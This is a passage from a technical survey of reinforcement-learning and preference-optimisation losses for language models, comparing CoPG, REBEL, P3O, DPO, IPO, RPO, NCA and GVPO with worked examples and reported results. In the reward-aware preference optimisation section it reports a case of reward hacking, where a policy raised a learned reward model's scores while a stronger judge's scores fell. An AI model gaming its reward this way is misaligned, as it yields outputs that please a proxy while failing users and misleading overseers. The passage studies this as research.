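Theorem 1 of the CoPG paper states that π* is the only maximiser of the average pair loss, provided that π_ref, μ₁ and μ₂ have the same support, i.e. give positive probability to the same responses. Because of its squared form, the loss reaches its maximum only if the regularised rewards are equal in every pair that can occur. When the supports are the same, any two of these responses can be paired, so all their regularised rewards must be equal, which happens only when the policy is π*.

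A finite dataset does not meet the condition, because it holds only a handful of responses per prompt and a language model gives positive probability to every sequence of tokens. Suppose the data for the three-response example contain only B and C. Training then raises the odds of B against C to the correct 7.4, and the loss is at its maximum. If the policy has one logit per response, A's logit never moves, and the policy ends at 24% A, 67% B and 9% C. A is the best response, but its probability has fallen from 33% because B's has risen. In a language model all responses share the same weights, so training on B and C would also move A, in a direction the loss does not control.

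However, the dataset does not have to contain every possible pair. If it pairs A with B and B with C, a perfect fit also determines the odds of A against C.

### The three-response experiment

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested the argument on the three responses from the first section, A, B and C, with scores of 2.5, 2 and 1 and β = 0.5. They drew 10,000 pairs. The first response in each pair was A, B or C with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the second with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. Most of the sampled responses were therefore C, the worst of the three. In 63% of pairs both responses were C, and these pairs contribute nothing to the gradient.

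The measure was regret, the amount by which J falls short of its maximum, and CoPG brought it to zero. IPO, a preference loss that uses only which response in a pair is better, converged to a biased solution. So did policy gradient with a value baseline, which estimates the policy's expected reward. Policy gradient without a baseline made the policy worse as training went on.

The formulas above show how this happens. For a policy with one logit per response, the table gives the average update to each logit, summed over both responses in a pair.

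| Current policy | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | CoPG | +0.20 | +0.21 | −0.40 |
| Uniform | Policy gradient, no baseline | −0.45 | −0.33 | +0.78 |
| Optimal | CoPG | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal | Policy gradient, no baseline | −2.68 | −0.57 | +3.25 |

CoPG at first raises B slightly more than A, because B is more common in the data. A overtakes it later, since training stops only when all three regularised rewards are equal. The policy gradient without a baseline raises C from the start, and would move even the optimal policy towards the data. Following its average update to the end gives a policy with about 19% A, 25% B and 56% C, and regret rises from 0.29 to 0.64.

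A value baseline does better because it is closer to c, which is 2.125 here. For instance, the optimal policy's average score before the penalty is 2.32. Using that score as the baseline would leave a push in the opposite direction, about a tenth as strong as the push with no baseline.

This experiment tests where each method converges when the data contain every response many times. Datasets for language models usually omit some possible responses, and the experiment cannot show how CoPG treats those. Flet-Berliac and colleagues also trained a language model on summarisation.

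### A fixed anchor or a moving one

CoPG and REBEL minimise the same squared error, so in practice they differ in their anchor and data. CoPG can make many passes over one dataset with one anchor, whereas REBEL updates the anchor and collects new data in every round.

CoPG's choice saves computation. A developer generates and scores the responses once, or collects them from elsewhere, and computes the reference model's log-probabilities once. Training then resembles supervised fine-tuning. β still sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so CoPG needs no second penalty like REBEL's.

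CoPG is at a disadvantage when a developer wants a large change in the policy. At β = 0.1, responses A and C need a log-ratio gap of 15, and CoPG has to fit that gap in a single regression. REBEL can reach the same policy in five rounds at β = 0.5, each with a gap of 3. It also samples from the new policy after each round, so a response whose probability has risen too far is likely to appear in the next batch, and its score can then correct the error. CoPG never trains on such a response if it was not in the dataset.

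REBEL's regret bound gives some idea of how serious this is. When y comes from a source ν other than π_t, the bound includes a second coverage factor, the largest ratio π_t(y|x)/ν(y|x). With a fixed dataset, this ratio grows as the policy improves. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more probable than the source did, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. Gao and colleagues proved their bound for a moving anchor, so it does not apply directly to CoPG, but CoPG has the same gap between training data and current output.

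Their objection to anchoring at the initial policy π_0 is different. They argue that the policy can move around π_0 without improving when a method collects new data in every round but keeps the old anchor. Each round then solves the same problem again with a different error, and the loss does not refer to the policy that the last round reached.

The objection is weak when CoPG trains on a fixed dataset, because there is only one loss to minimise and no sequence of rounds that could fail to improve. It does apply when a developer uses CoPG with fresh samples, and the collapse that Huang and colleagues constructed is then also a risk. With a stored dataset, a good response continues to pull the policy back towards it, however improbable it becomes.

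A moving anchor can carry errors from one round to the next. If a round overstates a response's score, the resulting policy gives that response too much probability and then becomes the next anchor. The next regression fits a further change on top of the mistake, whereas with a fixed anchor the loss still includes the whole error on the next pass over the data. REBEL's second penalty corrects such errors only slowly.

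The choice of objective is separate from the choice of data source. A developer can run CoPG on data that the current policy has just produced, or give REBEL a stored dataset for the second response in each pair. Stored responses are most useful when generating new ones takes a lot of compute and the dataset already includes good ones. If good responses are rare in the data, sampling new ones is more useful.

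### Pairwise PPO

A pair of responses can also enter the policy gradient without any regression. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, which introduces a method called P3O, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) start from REINFORCE with the policy's average score as the baseline. They then replace that average with the score of a second sampled response. Since the samples come from a slightly older policy π_old, both responses need an importance ratio, f = π/π_old. The gradient becomes

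½ · E[ (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) · f(y) · f(y') · (∇ln π(y|x) − ∇ln π(y'|x)) ].

On fresh samples, both ratios are 1 and P3O again reduces to two-sample RLOO. On older samples, the ratios make P3O's average update equal the true policy gradient for the score r, a property CoPG loses by omitting them. Each ratio covers a whole response, so their product can be large. If the policy makes each token of two 200-token responses 1% more probable, each ratio is 7.3 and the product exceeds 50. P3O therefore depends on recent samples and clipping.

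Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of clipping. One limits each response's ratio separately, as in PPO. The other stops the update once ln(π(y|x)/π(y'|x)) has moved by ε from its value under π_old. That movement is the log-ratio gap with π_old as the anchor, which REBEL fits to the reward gap. P3O only caps it, at the same value for every pair. With ε = 0.2, the cap is 0.2 whether the reward gap is 0.1 or 3. With β = 2, REBEL's targets for those two pairs would be 0.05 and 1.5.

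P3O's push also hardly weakens before the cap. In the previous section's worked pair, the product of the two ratios stays between 1.00 and 1.04 at every stage in the table. The joint clip gave more reward for a given KL divergence than the separate clip, and its results were more stable.

Wu and colleagues' main argument for pairs is that human preferences do not determine the level of the scores, so if all scores shift by an amount δ(x) that depends only on the prompt, an algorithm's updates should stay the same. They prove that P3O has this invariance and PPO does not. PPO subtracts its critic's prediction, and the advantage stays the same only if that prediction also shifts by exactly δ(x). A critic that starts from the same weights in both cases has to learn the shift first. CoPG and REBEL are also invariant, since they use only reward gaps. But RLOO and GRPO are too, because they subtract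 other responses' scores, so this is an argument for comparing responses to the same prompt in general, not for any one of these losses.

The experiments used models of 1 and 6 billion parameters and predate both REBEL and CoPG. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. Wu and colleagues also ran an online version of DPO, which labels fresh pairs with the reward model. On summarisation, online DPO needed a KL divergence 25% higher than P3O's to reach the same reward. On dialogue, it won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O when the reward model judged them, but only 45.4% when GPT-4 did.

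They hypothesize that DPO moves towards a goal policy along a path that does not necessarily trade KL divergence for reward efficiently, while each policy gradient step is meant to improve the policy. The same reasoning could apply to CoPG on stored data, where a step can lower J, but the DPO results are weak evidence for that because DPO also discards the size of the reward gap.

### Subtracting a comparison score

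*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term "contrastive", but for a method that changes only the reward. Before reinforcement learning begins, the method samples k responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and scores them. It then subtracts their mean score from the score of every response that the policy later gives to that prompt. PPO runs as usual, with its critic, clipping and KL penalty.

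The stored responses supply one number per prompt, and training never uses their log-probabilities. CoPG's loss instead acts on both responses directly, and its comparison changes with the policy because it includes the penalty. The subtracted mean is also the wrong baseline for stored data. In the three-response example, the mean would be 1.83, while the optimum requires a baseline of 2.125. PPO can use the mean because it samples from a recent policy.

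Since the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, it doesn't change the optimal policy, but the reported gains over ordinary PPO were still large. With Llama 7B as the base model, wins exceeded losses by 6 to 28 percentage points on four test sets in judgements by GPT-4 and human annotators together, and by 7 to 27 points with GPT-4 as the only judge.

Wu and colleagues' result on PPO suggests how this could happen. Subtracting the mean is a shift δ(x) of the kind that changes PPO's updates. It removes much of the difference in reward level between prompts, which the critic would otherwise have to learn. Shen and colleagues also divide rewards by a running standard deviation, and the subtraction can remove differences between prompts from that standard deviation too. On this reading, the method corrects a weakness of PPO that CoPG, REBEL and RLOO do not have.

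Shen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on errors in the reward model. For scores of 0 and 1, they derive an expected contrastive reward proportional to 1 − c₀ − c₁, where c₀ is the chance that a bad response gets a 1 and c₁ the chance that a good one gets a 0. They take this to mean that training relies less on prompts where the reward model is unreliable. But the same factor appears without any subtraction. If both error rates are 0.2, good responses score 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2, and subtracting the same number from both leaves the difference at 0.6.

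## Learning from which response is better instead of by how much

REBEL and CoPG need a numerical score for each response, but many datasets record only which of two responses an annotator preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO) train a policy on such labels without a reward model. Both keep the reference model as the anchor policy. As before, Δr is the reward gap between two responses and Δd is their log-ratio gap. For a labelled pair, each gap is the winning response y_w's value minus the losing response y_l's.

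### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the loss for training a reward model, −ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). Rafailov and colleagues replaced each score with β times the response's log-ratio plus the prompt's unknown number, the same inverted solution that REBEL uses. The number again cancels, which leaves the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −ln σ(β · Δd).

Gradient descent on this loss moves the weights in the direction

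β · σ(−β · Δd) · (∇ln π(y_w|x) − ∇ln π(y_l|x)).

The weight σ(−β · Δd) starts at one half and falls as the gap widens, but it never reaches zero, unlike the weight in a REBEL or CoPG step.

DPO can still recover the reward gap if annotators compare the same two responses many times. If they prefer y to y' with frequency p, the average loss is

−p · ln σ(β · Δd) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−β · Δd),

which has its minimum where σ(β · Δd) = p. Under the Bradley-Terry model p equals σ(Δr), so the minimum lies at Δd = Δr/β, the same target as in REBEL and CoPG. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, confirm that when preferences follow this model, DPO and the regularised objective have the same optimal policy.

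### IPO, and how CoPG turns into it

The same paper introduces IPO to fix DPO's behaviour when preferences are nearly unanimous. Azar and colleagues start from a general objective in which the policy maximises the average of Ψ(p), minus the usual KL penalty. Here p is the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from the data distribution μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. DPO corresponds to Ψ(p) = ln(p/(1−p)), which increases as much when p rises from 50% to 60% as when it rises from 99% to 99.33%, and goes to infinity as p approaches 1. If one of two responses always wins, the optimal policy never produces the other, however large β is.

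IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, so its reward is a response's win rate against μ. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, no log-ratio gap at the optimum can exceed 1/β. The win rate also depends on which responses it is measured against. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes these opponents from the reference model, while *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) allows any fixed policy. If the dataset consists mostly of bad responses, a mediocre one gets a high reward. This is why IPO reached a biased solution in the three-response experiment.

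To see what IPO asks of a single pair, suppose that μ produces only two responses, equally often, and that the first always beats the second. Counting a comparison with itself as half a win, the first response has a win rate of ¾ and the second has ¼. The difference is ½, and dividing by β gives the target in the IPO loss:

L_IPO = (Δd − 1/(2β))².

Azar and colleagues prove that this loss, averaged over labelled pairs drawn from μ, has the same minimiser as a regression on the true win rates. The minimiser is unique if μ and the reference model can produce the same responses, which is also the condition in CoPG's theorem.

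CoPG maximises Δr · Δd − (β/2) · (Δd)². With Δr = ½ for every pair, this becomes

½ · Δd − (β/2) · (Δd)² = 1/(8β) − (β/2) · (Δd − 1/(2β))².

The first term on the right is a constant, so maximising CoPG's objective now means minimising the IPO loss. Flet-Berliac and colleagues obtain this result by giving every winner a score of ¼ and every loser −¼. IPO is therefore a reward regression that treats every preference as equally strong.

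### Two reward gaps at β = 0.1

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response in a pair wins 52.5% of comparisons when the reward gap is 0.1 and 95.3% when it is 3. For these two reward gaps, the table shows the log-ratio gap at which each objective would stop, with the reference model as the anchor.

| Objective | Input for each pair | Target for gap 0.1 | Target for gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
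| REBEL or CoPG | Reward gap | 1 | 30 |
| IPO | One fixed label | 5 | 5 |
| DPO | One fixed label | No finite target | No finite target |
| IPO | Many Bradley-Terry labels | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| DPO | Many Bradley-Terry labels | 1 | 30 |

If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, a log-ratio gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, a gap of 5 means 148 to 1, and a gap of 30 means about ten trillion to 1. IPO with fixed labels produces a gap five times as large as reward regression does for the weak preference, and one sixth as large for the strong one. A smaller β would bring the gap for the strong preference closer to 30, but it would widen the gap for the weak one by the same amount.

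With fixed labels, DPO treats the two pairs identically. At a log-ratio gap of 5, the loss gradient with respect to the gap is still 76% of its initial size, and at 30 it is 9%. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps determine the final policy, and neither depends on how much better the winning response was.

### Why one label per pair does not reveal the gap

Preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, so the observed win frequency is 0 or 1, and an exact fit requires an infinite log-ratio gap. For the pair with a reward gap of 0.1, a single random label marks the lower-reward response as better 47.5% of the time.

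A few more labels would not solve the problem. In the pair with a gap of 3, ten annotators would all agree 62% of the time, and in those cases DPO would again have no finite target. In the other pair, estimating the reward gap with a standard error of about 0.05 would take roughly 1,600 labels.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues suggest that DPO needs several rankings of the same responses to reach the solution that theory predicts. These rankings must also vary at random, with the frequencies that the Bradley-Terry model gives. In their language-model experiments, the response with the higher reward-model score always wins, so further rankings would only repeat the first.

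A language model uses the same weights for every pair, so training on one pair affects how it fits the others. If annotators disagree over many similar pairs, the opposing gradients partly cancel, and the policy learns something like an average preference. This helps only as far as the network generalises, because a policy large enough to memorise the pairs can still fit every label.

A separate reward model trained on the same labels would also need infinite score gaps to fit them exactly. According to Azar and colleagues, regularisation makes the reward model underfit in practice, and the resulting finite scores keep the final policy near the reference model. DPO trains no reward model, so its policy is not constrained in this way.

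### What scores add, and what they bring with them

The strongest argument for scores is that one number replaces many labels. For example, if a program measures the fraction of unit tests that a response passes, reducing the scores to a winner and a loser discards information that took no extra work to collect. It also discards ties, which CoPG can use.

But a regression depends on the scale of the scores. If a reward model doubles all its scores, REBEL's targets in the example become 2 and 60, which has the same effect as halving β. The labels depend only on the order of the scores, so DPO and IPO don't need calibrated scores.

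Labels suppress a reward model's errors in the size of large gaps but magnify errors that change the sign of small ones. If the model estimates the gap of 3 as 9, the regression target rises from 30 to 90 and the label does not change. If it estimates the gap of 0.1 as −0.1, the regression target moves from 1 to −1, but IPO's target moves from 5 to −5. Labels avoid the reward model's errors entirely only when people, rather than the model, compare the responses.

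Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, question whether human labels express rewards. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where it is likely to lead and by what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, therefore models preferences with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable value. When two finished responses are treated as single actions, the reward and regret models agree, because the difference in regret is the reward gap with its sign reversed, so the argument matters for comparisons between intermediate steps. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data, but they support their account of human judgement mainly with earlier psychological research.

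### Reward-aware preference optimisation

A loss can keep DPO's logistic form and still use the reward gap. NVIDIA introduced reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) in 2024 for training its Nemotron-4 340B model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, extend it into a family of losses that measure the distance between β · Δd and Δr, after scaling the scores by a constant. With squared distance, RPO is the regression of CoPG. The other main choice is a KL divergence between the two win probabilities that these gaps imply. Up to a constant, it gives

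L = −σ(Δr) · ln σ(β · Δd) − σ(−Δr) · ln σ(−β · Δd).

This is DPO's average loss over infinitely many Bradley-Terry labels for the same pair. The scores give the win frequency directly, so the targets in the example are 1 and 30 without repeated labelling. DPO itself corresponds to an infinite reward gap. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes the same win frequency for every pair, so at a frequency of 90%, the target log-ratio gap is 22 for both pairs.

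The squared and logistic losses have the same target, but large reward gaps dominate the squared loss. At the start of training, squared error gives a pair with a reward gap of 30 ten times the gradient weight of a pair with a gap of 3. The logistic loss compares probabilities, so the weights are 0.50 and 0.45. A single extreme score therefore cannot dominate a batch under the logistic loss, but the policy also approaches very large targets slowly.

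Sun and colleagues compared the losses using a strong reward model as the judge instead of human annotators, so they knew the true scores. They trained Llama 3 models on 120,000 prompts. Each stored pair contained the highest-scoring of several responses and a random other one. The table gives the share of held-out prompts on which the judge scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's.

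| Responses | Source of the signal | Loss | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | Judge's labels | DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Stored pairs | Judge's scores | Logistic RPO | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Stored pairs | Judge's scores | Squared RPO | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| New responses | Judge's scores | Logistic RPO | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| New responses | Reward model trained on the labels | Logistic RPO | 57.3% | 52.9% |

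Training on the size of the reward gap in stored pairs worked no better than training on the winner alone, and squared error did clearly worse than either logistic loss. This counts against the idea that more information per pair must give a better policy, although REBEL and CoPG beat DPO in their own authors' experiments. Sun and colleagues' choice of pairs may have favoured DPO, since comparing the best response with a random one avoids many near-ties, where labels are least reliable. They also ran each 70-billion-parameter experiment only once.

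In the last two rows, the results of training on new responses depended heavily on the quality of the scores. They were the best in the table with the judge's own scores and the worst with a reward model trained on the preference labels. DPO, which used those labels directly, did far better than training with the learned reward model. During that training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, a case of reward hacking. New responses give a policy more opportunities to exploit a reward model's errors than stored ones do, so the comparison with DPO does not isolate the effect of replacing labels with learned scores.

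DPO can also train on new responses. In iterative DPO, as in the online version that Wu and colleagues tested, a reward model labels new pairs of responses from the current policy. Gao and colleagues implement it by replacing REBEL's squared error with the DPO loss and keeping the same sampling, so the two methods differ only in whether they use the size of the reward gap. Sun and colleagues also make the current policy the new reference model after each round. With logistic RPO, this raised the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on a second set of prompts from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three.

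### Several scored responses at once

When a prompt has more than two scored responses, a developer who wants to use DPO usually keeps the best one and pairs it with one of the others. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, propose two losses that use all K responses. The first, InfoNCA, imagines that one response came from the optimal policy and the others from the reference model. The probability that response i is the one from the optimal policy is

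w_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α),

where α sets how sharply the scores separate the responses. InfoNCA computes a second set of probabilities in the same way from β times the policy's log-ratios, and minimises the cross-entropy between the two. With two responses and α = 1, the result is the logistic RPO loss. As α approaches zero, the best response gets all the weight and the loss becomes DPO.

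In the three-response example, where A, B and C score 2.5, 2 and 1, setting α = 0.5 and β = 1 gives weights of 71%, 26% and 4%. The InfoNCA loss is lowest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 2. These are the optimal policy's gaps, but all three log-ratios could fall by the same amount without changing the loss.

The second loss, NCA, looks at each response separately and asks the policy to classify it as coming from the optimal policy or the reference model:

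L_NCA = −Σ_i [ w_i · ln σ(β · d(y_i)) + (1/K) · ln σ(−β · d(y_i)) ],

where d(y_i) is the response's log-ratio. Each term has its own minimum, at β · d(y_i) = ln(K · w_i). In the example, these targets are 0.75 for A, −0.25 for B and −2.25 for C, exactly the log-ratios of the optimal policy. NCA thus fixes the level as well as the gaps, using the K responses to estimate the normalising constant. With only a preference label for two responses and β = 0.1, it gives the winner a log-ratio target of 6.9 and pushes the loser down without limit. The positive target counteracts DPO's tendency to make both responses less probable.

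Chen and colleagues tested the losses on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with four scored responses per prompt. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, InfoNCA scored 7.63, NCA 7.52, IPO 7.45 and DPO 7.34. In direct comparisons with DPO, InfoNCA won 56.9% and NCA 59.4%. Chen and colleagues credit the additional responses for the improvement. DPO with three pairs per prompt won 58.1% against ordinary DPO, so the additional responses could account for most of the gain even without their scores. Sun and colleagues, however, found no significant benefit from using four stored responses instead of two.

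### Preferences that form a cycle

Scores always put responses in an order, but preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score. Every reward gap is then zero, so REBEL leaves the policy unchanged, even if the policy nearly always answers A and most annotators would rather have C.

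Gao and colleagues handle this case by replacing the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability P(y ≻ y'|x) that y beats y'. They define

l(y,y') = 2 · P(y ≻ y'|x) − 1,

which is 1 for a certain win, 0 for an even contest and −1 for a certain loss. In each round they sample a third response y'' from the current policy π_t as a common opponent, and use l(y,y'') − l(y',y'') as the reward gap in REBEL's squared loss. A squared loss fits the average of its targets, so over many opponents the reward of a response becomes twice its win rate against the current policy, minus 1. If the preference model returns only a winner, the same averaging works with the difference between two win-or-lose results.

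Suppose the policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The win rates against this policy are 50% for A, 46% for B and 54% for C. REBEL therefore raises the probability of C, which does well against A, the most common response. Once C becomes common, the probability of B rises, and then that of A.

The aim is a minimax winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a response and the preferred response wins. Here the minimax winner is the uniform policy, since a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons to one that always answers C. The game is symmetric, so one model can play both sides. Gao and colleagues build on a self-play method by Swamy and colleagues, who proved that exact mirror descent on these changing win rates quickly finds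 an approximate minimax winner.

In this example, however, exact updates circle the uniform policy, and each one moves slightly further from it. The average of the policies over many rounds comes close to uniform if the steps are small, but the last policy may not. Also, if one response beats each of the others, the minimax winner always gives that response, even if it wins only 51% of the comparisons against each.

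IPO leads to a related equilibrium when its opponents also come from the current policy. Its optimal policy then has to satisfy

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π)/β),

where P(y beats π) is the win rate of y against the policy itself. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which both players also pay for their distance from the reference model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes this online version of IPO as equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm from research on learning Nash equilibria from human feedback. The penalty damps the cycling, and it makes the size of a victory matter again. At β = 0.1, a response that wins 51% of comparisons with its only rival ends up with a log-ratio gap of 0.1, which raises its odds by about 11%.

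## Groups and single responses: dealing with the normalising constant

Pairwise losses remove the normalising constant Z(x) by subtracting one response's terms from another's, so every prompt needs at least two scored responses. GRPO and similar methods sample a group of responses for each prompt, and the group can supply an estimate of β · ln Z(x). Other datasets hold only one response per prompt, such as a single answer with a user's rating, so the constant has to come from another source, for example earlier samples from the reference model.

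### Every pair in a group

Write R_i for the regularised reward R_β(x,y_i) of response i in a group of G, and R̄ for the group's mean. REBEL's loss for two responses is (R_i − R_j)². Summed over all pairs, it satisfies

Σ_{i<j} (R_i − R_j)² = G · Σ_i (R_i − R̄)².

To prove this, let i and j both run over the whole group, which counts every pair twice. Expanding the square gives

Σ_i Σ_j (R_i − R_j)² = 2G · Σ_i R_i² − 2 · (Σ_i R_i)² = 2G · (Σ_i R_i² − G · R̄²) = 2G · Σ_i (R_i − R̄)²,

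and halving both ends gives the identity. For scores of 2.5, 2 and 1 and a policy that still equals its anchor, the three squared gaps are 0.25, 2.25 and 1, which add up to 3.5. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 1.17, a third of that.

A group of 16 has 120 pairs, and the identity replaces them with 16 deviations. Since the deviations sum to zero, a change in R̄ has no first-order effect on the loss, and gradient descent on Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² moves the weights in the direction

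2β · Σ_i (R_i − R̄) · ∇ln π(y_i|x).

On the first step the weights are r_i − r̄, as in GRPO without its division by the standard deviation.

Dividing the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the regularised reward under the sampling distribution. With two responses, this estimate is half of REBEL's loss. Groups of any size, including pairs, therefore have the same expected loss, up to a constant factor, and the same solution. Larger groups make the loss estimate less noisy. For example, if regularised rewards are normally distributed, comparing 16 responses with one another gives an estimate with 47% less variance than splitting them into eight pairs.

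### Group variance policy optimisation

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, arrived at this loss by asking which weights w_i in an update Σ_i w_i · ∇ln π(y_i|x) make the constant disappear. It cancels whenever the weights for a prompt add up to zero. Their method, group variance policy optimisation (GVPO), uses

w_i = (r_i − r̄) − β · (d_i − d̄),

where d_i is the log-ratio of response i and the bars denote group means. This weight equals R_i − R̄. GVPO is therefore REBEL applied to every pair in the group, and it also takes the latest policy as its anchor in each round. As with CoPG, the optimal policy is the only minimiser of the expected loss if the sampling distribution can produce every response that the anchor can. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt in their main experiments.

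*GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) added more competing methods and a wider set of tasks. The table shows its results averaged over either five mathematics benchmarks or the five domains of Reasoning Gym, a collection of more than 100 reasoning tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Before training | GRPO | GVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 35.0% | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 22.8% | 24.4% | 27.7% |
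| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ten random seeds | Mathematics | Not reported | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Reasoning Gym | 13.8% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GVPO also beat seven other methods. The best of these, at 49.3%, was GSPO, a GRPO variant with one importance ratio per response. But in the only comparison with repeated runs, GVPO led by 1.2 points, much less than in the other comparisons. It was ahead on all five benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.0 points, while individual runs varied by about 1 to 2 points. In the 2025 experiments, the competing methods also used settings from their original papers, which may not have suited this task. Zhang and colleagues did not compare GVPO with REBEL, so the results do not show what using all pairs adds.

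They also tested the loss on older data by replacing some fresh responses with ones from earlier in training. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight responses per prompt, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark remained similar across the mixtures. Reusing responses reduces the amount of text that has to be generated.

Expanding the variance splits GVPO's loss into three parts: the usual advantage term, the variance of ln π over the responses, and the covariance of ln π with ln π_anchor. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the variance or only the covariance, the model produced incoherent text and scored zero on every benchmark. These results are less informative than they look, because removing one part creates a large update even before the policy has moved. When the policy equals its anchor, the two parts cancel exactly. If two responses differ by 50 in log-probability, the term left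 after removing one part is 5 at β = 0.1, while the gap between a right and a wrong answer is only 1. Removing both parts is a fairer test, because it leaves an ordinary policy gradient with the group mean as its baseline. With both removed, the model improved at first but diverged after about 10% of training.

*GVPO++* applies the loss to distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher. With the score ln(π_teacher/π_anchor) and β = 1, the optimal policy is the teacher, and the constant is zero because the teacher's probabilities add up to one. Zhang and colleagues found that the student's responses kept getting shorter under policy gradient training, so they divided each log-ratio by a power of the response's length. This division reintroduces an unknown constant, which subtracting the group mean removes. The method compares whole responses, so the teacher and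 the student can use different vocabularies. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, GVPO averaged 36.0% on the mathematics benchmarks and policy gradient averaged 24.8%. Much of that difference may come from the length correction, since GVPO generally did worse with little or no correction.

### VarGrad and trajectory balance

This loss predates its use with language models. VarGrad, a method from 2020, uses it to fit a probability model to a target distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) describes the version for language models. It estimates ln Z(x) by averaging r_i/β − d_i over the group, treats this estimate as fixed, and minimises the squared difference between the log-probabilities of the policy and the target. The estimate multiplied by β is R̄, so the loss is again the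 variance of the regularised rewards. Treating the estimate as fixed doesn't change the gradient, because the deviations from the group mean sum to zero.

On fresh samples, the average regularised reward is the objective J(π), which equals β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), as shown in the first section. The group mean therefore underestimates the constant β · ln Z(x) by β · KL(π ‖ π*) on average. This error disappears as the policy reaches the optimum, so it does not bias the solution.

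Trajectory balance, from 2022, comes from research on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects such as molecules step by step and aim to produce each one with probability proportional to its reward. A molecule can often be assembled in several orders, which requires an additional term in the loss. A text has only one order, and the loss reduces to

( ln Z(x) + ln π(y|x) − ln π_anchor(y|x) − r(x,y)/β )².

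This loss is the squared difference between β · ln Z(x) and the regularised reward, divided by β². The normalising constant Z(x) is a separate quantity in the loss, so a single response is enough if a developer knows or learns its value. VarGrad replaces that value with an estimate from a group of responses.

Fawkes and Hartford extend the squared loss to a whole family. Let Δ = ln π(y|x) − ln π*(y|x), which is positive when the policy makes a response too probable. Their loss is

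L_f(Δ) = ∫₀^Δ [f′(exp(t)) − f′(1)] dt,

where f is a convex function that defines a divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Different choices of f give different divergences, including the KL divergence in either direction. On fresh samples, the gradient of the loss is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that divergence. On other data the loss keeps the same minimiser, provided that the data cover every response the optimal policy can produce. The agreement between squared error and policy gradient on fresh samples is thus one case of a general rule.

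Choosing f(u) = u · ln u gives ½Δ², the squared loss, and corresponds to KL(π ‖ π*), the divergence that the standard objective minimises. Choosing f(u) = −ln u reverses the direction, to KL(π* ‖ π), and gives Δ + exp(−Δ) − 1. If the policy makes a good response 148 times too rare (Δ ≈ −5), the squared loss is 12.5 and the reversed loss is 142. If the response is 148 times too common, the squared loss is still 12.5, but the reversed loss is only 4. The reversed loss therefore penalises a policy mainly for missing good responses, which encourages variety. In a synthetic test with many separate high-reward regions, Fawkes and Hartford found that training with the reversed loss reached more of the regions than training with the squared loss. Losses of this kind also gave more varied policies in molecule design and language-model training.

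The best constant also depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the mean. For the reversed KL loss, minimising over an unknown ln Z(x) gives the logarithm of the average of exp(r_i/β − d_i). When the policy still equals its anchor, this reduces to ln(mean of exp(r_i/β)), the log-sum-exp estimate that several methods below use with squared error.

### GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong answers

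Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO works because it contrasts good responses with bad ones, and that groups do not have to be large enough to estimate the average reward accurately. The argument is easiest to see for rewards of 1 and 0. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) works it out for GRPO without clipping. If m responses in a group of G are right and n are wrong, the advantages are √(n/m) for each right response and −√(m/n) for each wrong one. The gradient becomes

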